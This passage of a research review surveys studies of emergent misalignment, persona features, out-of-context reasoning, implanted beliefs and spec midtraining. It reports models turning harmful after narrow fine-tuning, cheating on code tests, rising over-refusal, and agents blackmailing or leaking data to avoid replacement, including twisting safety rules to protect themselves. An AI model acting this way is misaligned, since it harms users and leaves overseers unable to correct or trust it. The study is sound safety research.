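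Bad medical advice and praise for Hitler probably belong to one concept because the people and characters in pretraining text tend to do many such things or none of them, so "is a bad guy" helps predict what someone will say next. A general concept of harm may also describe the bad medical advice unusually well because GPT-4o wrote it by following a short instruction to give subtly harmful answers.

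Ordinary training doesn't seem to reach a narrower solution by chance, either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run that matched the others' training loss behaved much better in general. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the training data, the more harmful it became elsewhere.

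### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible concept using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, each active on particular kinds of text. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They then tested the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice.

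The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" feature because it was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their harmful answers. The change in this one feature perfectly separated the harmful models from the harmless ones.

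This counts as attachment by the alteration test because the network already had the concept, fine-tuning made it more active, and behavior changed when the researchers altered it. Other groups have found something similar with simpler methods. Betley and colleagues describe work on "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that researchers can add or subtract, during training or afterward, to change how harmful the model becomes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in which adding a single direction caused up to 50% of answers to be harmful and deleting it removed the harm. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models fine-tuned on different narrow topics end up with almost the same direction.

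After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Llama-3.3-70B still had a usable concept of honesty, but its behavior depended on that concept less than before. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this training raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the fine-tuned model's activity along an honesty direction they had taken from the original Llama. Depending on the method, its honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above the original model's score, and its rate of harmful answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%.

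Retraining may weaken a harmful character in most situations while leaving it in place in others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its harmful answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites later experiments in which, after harmless fine-tuning, general tests no longer detected the problem, yet the models still gave harmful answers to prompts that resembled their original training data.

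### One character or several

The toxic persona accounts for only part of the change in behavior. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. The kind of harm also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

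A single rate of harmful answers hides such differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on about 3,200 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out prompts on the same topic as the training data. If a model showed a behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterward, they scored the change as

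$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Some of this variation may have little to do with character. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, and a less capable model gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapters may not have reached the parts that mattered.

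Domingues and colleagues also asked every model Betley's eight questions. The rate of harmful answers predicted well how much a model had changed overall, but poorly which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behavior. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset produced no harmful answers to the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31, averaged across models.

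Measured rates of misalignment depend on which answers researchers count. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including one of fantasy stories. The AI judge that most studies use marked some of the model's answers as misaligned because they had drifted into fiction. Hao and Andrews argue that researchers should count only answers that show a general change of character, not those that bring the training topic into unrelated conversations. When they told the judge what the training data were and asked it to make this distinction, the rates dropped. Jan Betley replied that such miscounting matters more for comparing the effect's strength across models than for establishing whether it exists.

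Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that vague concepts and weak experimental designs lead researchers to read too much into what models do. Domingues and colleagues cite Gupta and Nutter's finding that a different judge or cutoff can substantially change the rate for the same answers. These objections make the published percentages unreliable measures of the effect's size. They cast less doubt on whether the effect is real, since Betley's secure-code models and the original GPT-4o did not show it, and altering internal features strengthens or weakens it.

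Fine-tuning may also damage all the characters a model can play. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings on the scale 19% of the time, while the version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. Its characters were also cruder, and their answers varied more when the researchers repeated a question. Training on secure code had both effects to a lesser degree, raising extreme ratings to 48%, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

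### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

A designer would like to know in advance whether a trained behavior will stay where it was taught. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models to be unsafe or sycophantic on one topic, using many different training settings, and compared the rate of the behavior on that topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with its rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates roughly follow

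$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. For a given pair of topics, different models fell close to the same line.

The table uses an invented value of −0.8 for $\alpha$ to show what this means:

| Rate on the trained topic | Rate elsewhere, slope $\beta=0.6$ | Rate elsewhere, slope $\beta=0.4$ |
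|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 84% | 42% | 34% |

A model trained for less time or with a smaller step size spreads the behavior less only because it has learned it less well. Changing the slope is more useful. Mukherjee and colleagues did this by training only three consecutive layers. When they taught models to give unsafe medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63 if they trained the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained the last three.

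The researchers also tested whether a line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth. It typically explained about 67% of the variation in how far unsafe behavior spread, and about 94% for sycophancy. Sycophancy also spread almost completely. A model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance or sports, whichever layers the researchers trained. A designer who accidentally rewards a little flattery on one topic could therefore get a model that flatters people on many others.

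How far a trained behavior spreads also depends on the instructions the model receives during training. OpenAI once rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures while it played a "nerdy" character, and the chatbot started mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant, which influences all the others it plays. If so, changes to the default character should spread widely, while training a very different character should affect only that one.

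To test this, they trained 120 models, covering four behaviors (one was mentioning goblins), 15 instructions and two base models. They measured how narrow each result was by taking the behavior's rate under the training instruction and subtracting its average rate under other instructions. Before training, they had measured how much each instruction changed the model's internal activity compared with the default. The bigger this change, the narrower the result tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

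They then moved a character closer to the default by training the model to answer the same way under a "playful" instruction as it did without one. When they taught it sycophancy under the playful instruction, the gap in sycophancy between that instruction and the others was 5.6 percentage points instead of 26. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Some of this broadening may come from extra training, because training an unrelated character hardly moved the playful one but still reduced the sycophancy gap to 16.9 points.

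These experiments measure how behavior spreads between instructions rather than topics, but they suggest that a designer who wants honesty to apply everywhere should teach it to the default assistant. A designer can also confine a behavior by penalizing changes to a chosen reference character, much as Soligo and colleagues penalized changes on non-medical questions. In reinforcement learning on code, this penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the models kept the accuracy they had gained.

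Predicting which questions will bring out harmful answers is harder. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each question, before any harmful fine-tuning. This activity explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the model's answers were after fine-tuning. The harmfulness of the answers therefore depends on both what the model had learned earlier and the fine-tuning data.

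### Whether good behavior spreads too

If training a model on bad medical advice can bring out a generally malicious character, training it on good medical advice might bring out a generally decent one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations in which a good answer required one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or willingness to accept correction. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited earlier but nobody can find, and the assistant should withdraw the claim. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run.

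The resulting model did better than one trained without them on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model also did at least as well on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. This model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On a test made up of programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the share of tasks in which the model behaved honestly rose from 13.6% to 40%. In the reverse experiment, training on conversations that excluded health and science still improved the model's answers on health.

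The improvement depended on the reward. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of the ten tests Jagadeesh and colleagues checked, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of them. This resembles Betley's experiment with the security class, where the same code had a different effect once the context changed what it implied about the assistant.

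Some of the improvement came from refusing more requests. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. When the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The beneficial training also seemed to protect the model from later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The two models differed in more than the beneficial conversations, so the comparison doesn't show that those conversations caused the smaller drop. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench good behavior in general.

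The results are encouraging for a designer who wants to attach a model's behavior to a good concept, but they don't show which concept the behavior was attached to. The graders scored answers against written criteria for each trait, so a model that cared about honesty would have earned the same reward as one that had learned what such graders look for. The researchers considered the related possibility that the model had learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. The model still did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, where this is less likely, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

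## Language models that act on facts they have only read

The models that became broadly harmful were trained on examples of bad answers, and the broadly beneficial ones were rewarded for good answers. Language models can also learn a behavior from documents that describe it, without examples or rewards. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, which means acting on information that appeared in training documents but not in the prompt. A designer might also be able to attach a behavior to a concept this way, by training the model on documents that state the link.

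### A chatbot that speaks German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a language model can act on facts it has only read, in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them. According to one description, a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, but the training text contained no examples of Pangolin answering. The researchers then asked questions in English and had the model reply as each chatbot.

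The model failed when the training text repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times. At most 6% of its replies fit the descriptions, compared with 2% for the original GPT-3, and the researchers attributed that difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the rate rose to 17%. Adding example replies from other chatbots raised it further, but the examples had no effect without paraphrases. Larger models also did better.

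Paraphrases may help partly because they present a fact in more than one order. These models learn a fact only in the order they read it. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model is no more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was.

Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them. A model *knows* a description if it can repeat it, and *enacts* it if it behaves as described when a prompt asks for that character. The description *steers* the model if it affects the model's behavior even when the prompt doesn't mention the character. GPT-3 mostly knew the descriptions and sometimes enacted them. It could already write German, so the documents only had to connect a name to that skill.

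Berglund and colleagues then tested whether such documents could influence reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of the small model LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, but left the Pangolin ones out of one copy's data. Both copies then practiced writing movie reviews in response to an English prompt that named Pangolin. The reward was

$$R = s + 10\,g$$

where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and $g$ is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that had read about Pangolin was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 updates, and its average reward reached about 9.2. The other copy never discovered German. It learned to write positive reviews and stayed below 1.

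The policy gradient rule explains the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every review earns a reward of 0.5 for positivity and a German review earns another 10, for a total of 10.5. If the model writes German 5% of the time, the average reward is 1, and the model's score for German rises by $0.05\times 9.5=0.475$ times the step size. If it writes German once in a million tries, the score rises by only about 0.00001 times the step size.

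The same reward therefore reinforced different behaviors in the two copies, depending on what each had read beforehand. But German received about ten times as much reward as English, so the documents helped training find the behavior with the higher reward rather than choose between equally rewarded ones. Afterward, the model tended to write in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so its behavior no longer depended on the description that had started it.

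### From examples to a concept the model can name

A model can also infer a concept from scattered examples during fine-tuning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned only on the distances and directions between places with code names, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked what City 50337 was, a model could answer that it was Paris, and it could name the country and a typical food. Training had linked the code name to what the model already knew about Paris, even though coordinates alone would have predicted the distances just as well.

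Other models in the same work stated the formula for a function after training only on its inputs and outputs, or estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips. The models did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt and did not let the models reason step by step. This suggests that the models combined the evidence during training rather than when answering. The ability was unreliable, and the models failed entirely on some functions.

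A model can also find a name for its own behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices between two options, such as a sure $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The answer in the training data was always the gamble, and words like "risk" never appeared. Asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A copy trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious".

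The gambling model also tended to call other people risk-seeking, such as a friend called Lucy. Betley and colleagues nearly eliminated this by adding questions about six other people to the training data, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give. The model then stopped attributing its own taste for risk even to people who weren't in the new data. A designer can therefore use contrasting examples to control whom a learned trait applies to.

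In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them broadly harmful, and as less harmful after further fine-tuning reversed this.

The training facts can each be harmless. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it behave more generally as if it belonged to the 19th century. Together, the names suggest a speaker from an earlier time.

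A correct self-description shows that the model has connected its behavior to a concept, but not that the concept causes the behavior. The model could have learned the behavior and the description separately. Checking whether the concept is the cause requires looking inside the network.

### One direction added everywhere

An adapter can in principle change a network's activity differently at every word. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters trained on tasks like these mostly make the same change each time. If $h$ is a layer's activity at some word, the adapter turns it into roughly

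$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where the direction $v$ stays the same and only the amount $c$ varies. The researchers trained adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what each one added at 20 words of a training example and 20 words of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line.

Adding $v$ to the original model without the adapter also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. A single vector trained from scratch worked at least as well as the adapter, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both failed. For the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to $v$ included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Russian words for reduction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, so pushing the model toward it improves performance on the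 training task and also changes behavior on all the others. If so, training attached a goal to a concept the model had already learned.

Some of their results fit this explanation less well. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so it did not act everywhere. Different training runs on the same function also produced vectors pointing in quite different directions. None resembled the obvious candidate, the average activity for the real concept minus the activity for the code name. If the model has one ready-made representation of each concept, training doesn't always find it.

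The single direction may also be a side effect of narrow data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. The average difference in activity revealed what the models had been trained on. When they added this difference to a model trained to like cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced a joke about cats.

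Minder and colleagues then removed the shift by restoring the original activity along that direction. Three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers therefore regard the shift as overfitting, because always representing a theme lowers the loss when every training document shares it. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the shift considerably, and training on varied chat produced little or no shift, so this mechanism is not a reliable way to attach a goal when developers fine-tune on a broad range of tasks.

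### How deeply implanted beliefs hold

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* generalizes Berglund's use of paraphrases. Researchers write a detailed account of a world in which some claim is true, then have a language model produce thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. They train the target model to predict these documents, as in pretraining. They can also use the method to measure a model's motives, by changing its beliefs about its situation and observing how it behaves.

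Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model holds such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. When they left out both the web pages and the tag that marked the synthetic documents, the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

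One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and took the extra heat into account when asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens. It usually kept its implanted beliefs when the researchers warned it that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. A model that had received the claim only in its prompt abandoned it much more easily. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference.

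The model's internal activity also suggested that it believed the implanted claims. A simple detector, trained on the model's activity for ordinary true and false statements, classified the false version of most implanted claims as true and the correct version as false. In a harder test on a smaller Llama, detectors trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because synthetic documents use more words that express surprise, and the detectors may have picked up on that.

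Trained beliefs in blatant falsehoods were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they point out that safety applications may need beliefs about norms. A model could firmly believe that its developers value honesty and still not be honest. A designer would therefore want to know whether training a model on documents about how an AI behaves changes what the model does.

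### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and read about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model read ordinary web text, and another read similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

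The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

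| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The rise between them is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make AI worse, especially since it vanished on questions the documents didn't cover. The fall to 9% and 6% is much more convincing. The good documents also worked better than the filter, perhaps because they often showed an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose otherwise.

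All four models then received the same post-training, which combined imitation of 2.15 million conversations with training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. Developers may not need to add such documents early, since adding them only in the last 1% of training before post-training led to a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout.

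The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behavior is easier to train out of it. If so, having a concept helps later training act on it, even when the designer wants the model to avoid the concept.

This experiment resembles the prior-learning test, but it fails the control. The models already behaved differently before post-training, so the documents may have produced the good behavior by themselves. The test is also easier than real work, because the models only choose the better of two described actions and don't have to carry it out. The models are small, and each training recipe ran only once. The good documents also didn't prevent the models from becoming broadly harmful when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data.

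### Descriptions that take effect later

Hahm and colleagues ran an experiment that passes the control. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture. Afterward, neither model discouraged human friendships, even when asked questions designed to elicit this behavior.

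The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of explaining science like a rubber duck. The models began urging users to let their friendships drift away, although none of the examples did this. Models fine-tuned on the same examples without first reading about Ducky showed no such change. The results were similar for two other characters, an alien that studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity and a character that loves owls and acacia trees. Across the three characters and two models, fine-tuning on one trait led the model to show the other in 23% to 93% of answers.

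This is good evidence that documents can change what later fine-tuning attaches. The effect was fairly specific. After reading about the alien, Qwen talked of conquest when the researchers trained it to be interested in quantum mechanics, but rarely or never when they trained it to be interested in chemistry or AI. Across all three characters, the hidden trait appeared in at most 10% of answers after training on substitute traits like these, compared with at least 49% after training on the trait in the documents.

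The same models show the difference between enacting a description and being steered by it. When a prompt told Qwen to show the harmless trait, without naming the character or the other trait, the other trait appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Without such a prompt, the other trait appeared only after fine-tuning had made the harmless trait part of the model's ordinary behavior.

Traits can also be linked in a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character that discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led Qwen to recommend whisky in 64% of relevant answers, though no document mentioned both whisky and rubber ducks. Someone reading the training documents one at a time could easily miss the connection.

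These were favorable conditions for forming a link. For example, the instructions for writing the owl documents included the claim that anyone with a different favorite animal also has a different favorite tree. Real pretraining text rarely contains such definite claims, and Hahm and colleagues do not establish whether links like this form from it. The broad harm that results from training on insecure code suggests that some do, since presumably nobody wrote documents to connect bad code with praise for Nazis.

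A designer could use such links, for instance by having a model read a statement of its intended values before fine-tuning. Documents can also break a link. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks also became misaligned more broadly. The broader misalignment disappeared when the models had first read documents that separated such cheating from bad behavior in general. Hahm and colleagues likewise stopped the hidden traits from emerging by training Qwen against them before the second stage. In both cases, the researchers knew in advance which link to break.

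## The cheese-preference experiment

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write long documents, called model specs or constitutions, about how their models should behave. They usually teach the behavior by fine-tuning on examples, but the examples may fit several values, and the model may learn one that the developers didn't intend. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested whether reading about the spec before fine-tuning can determine which value a model learns. It applies the prior-learning test very directly, by keeping the fine-tuning fixed and changing only what the model read first.

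### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer affordable things, but has only example answers about cheese. These answers express a liking for cream cheese, for instance, and a dislike of Brie. A general preference for affordable things would explain them, but so would a preference for American things, or only for certain cheeses.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of synthetic documents. One set attributed the assistant's taste in cheese to its belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to its support for America. They then trained both copies to chat as an assistant and to state the same cheese preferences. The published cheese data consist of 5,129 short exchanges in which the assistant states a preference without giving a reason.

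The *Model Spec Midtraining* collection has 6,400 documents for the America copy, including product reviews, a podcast transcript and invented internal reports from Meta. Their message is obvious, since they describe Llama by name and 1,400 of them come under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy".

The two copies then gave different answers on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The America copy gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

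The researchers also trained models on the documents and on chat, but not on the cheese data. These models showed the values less strongly than models that were also trained on the cheese data. The cheese examples had therefore strengthened preferences about art and politics, even though the examples mentioned neither topic.

An idealized learner shows how the two stages could work together. Suppose it considers four explanations of the assistant's tastes and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

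$$P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{examples})\propto P(\text{examples}\mid\text{explanation})\,P(\text{explanation})$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | After the affordability documents | After the cheese examples too |
|---|---|---|
| Likes affordable things | 20% | 80% |
| Likes American things | 1% | 4% |
| Likes only these cheeses | 4% | 16% |
| Has no such preferences | 75% | 0% |

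The first three explanations predict the cheese examples equally well, so the examples multiply the probability of each by four. They don't change the 20-to-1 ratio between affordability and America, which comes entirely from the documents. With the America documents, the first two rows would swap. This Bayesian learner shows the same pattern as the two Llamas, although gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule. The documents alone have a modest effect, and the examples make it much larger without determining its direction.

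### How much control the documents give

The two copies differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the documents must have caused the difference in their behavior. It is harder to show that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese examples. Perhaps the documents and the examples each pushed the model toward affordability, and the two effects added up. Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the rubber-duck character rules this out more clearly, because its documents had no visible effect until fine-tuning began.

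The wording of the documents seems to matter. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li's team found that the documents had to explain the behavior as a direct consequence of the value, and that including both was not enough. A designer who uses this method therefore has to know which behaviors the later examples will contain and write an explanation that covers them.

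The cheese experiment shows a choice between two values that the researchers picked because both fit the data. Llama had presumably learned a great deal about prices and America in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer could attach the same cheese preferences to any concept, including one the network barely represents. It also put no pressure on the chosen value, since the model gives up nothing by stating a preference for a cheap painting. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) applied such pressure in an experiment about dispatching trading ships.

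### Agents that discover they will be replaced

In Li and colleagues' second test, the model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending. The researchers trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant followed it. Each conversation was a single question and answer, without email or tools, so the test was very different from the training.

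The comparison method also fine-tuned models on conversations that followed the spec, with written reasoning before each answer. It is based on one stage of OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about its rules.

| Model | Harmful actions at first | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

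Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked far better than either alone. Models trained on the documents and then on answers *without* written reasoning also did better than models trained only on answers with written reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad plans, since training on the reasoning may make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

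Training on the documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed to reach the same result, by a factor of about 40 on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it. But this advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B with written reasoning took almost no harmful actions, whether or not it had been trained on the documents. Both rates were too close to zero for the test to reveal a difference, and Li and colleagues say a harder test is needed.

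This experiment answers a different question from the cheese-preference one. The fine-tuning examples already showed the intended behavior, and the documents helped that behavior extend to a new situation. No second group of models was trained on a competing explanation of the same conversations, so the drop from 68% to 5% isn't evidence that a designer can choose between values.

A model could also take fewer harmful actions because it has become less capable, since blackmail takes some planning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues did not report ability tests for Qwen3-32B, and that training on another model's reasoning can damage a model's abilities. Here, Claude wrote the reasoning and answers. But the models trained without the documents also trained on Claude's answers, so such damage probably doesn't explain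 why the documents helped.

In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that the order of training matters a lot. On this view, a network with no concept of itself can absorb the documents as facts about the assistant it will become, but a model that already knows what it is might conclude that its developers want a certain performance and play along for now. One of the researchers replied that this is why the method normally starts from a pretrained model, as in the cheese experiment. The replacement test used models already trained as assistants because the team wanted to know whether the method would work on finished models. The researcher also agreed that a capable enough model might later work out that some of its training documents were synthetic.

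### Rules and the reasons for them

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind each one, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. They made the second and third equally long so that length couldn't explain a difference in their results.

Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. Explanations were better than more rules at preventing what the researchers call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. As The Decoder describes it, a model might argue that its own deletion would be irreversible, and that the rules require it to prevent irreversible actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%,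 respectively.

A rule against irreversible actions, given without a reason, fits both the concept of protecting people from lasting harm and the concept of protecting the model from deletion. Stating the reason distinguishes the two concepts. More specific rules can also distinguish them, but only in the situations their writer thought of.

Anthropic found that reasons also matter in fine-tuning examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something harmful in situations much like the test. This reduced its rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful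 advice.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate run on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. That reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behavior the documents described, so the run didn't test whether the benefit would survive training that rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

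They also noticed that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what *it* thinks. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI got much weaker results from a different kind of document. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), it trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AIs and another on their stories about badly behaved AIs, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. The stories still affected answers to multiple-choice questions like those they were based on. But the two copies behaved similarly on most conversation tests, and on tests of agents their average scores were no different from those of a copy trained on neither set.

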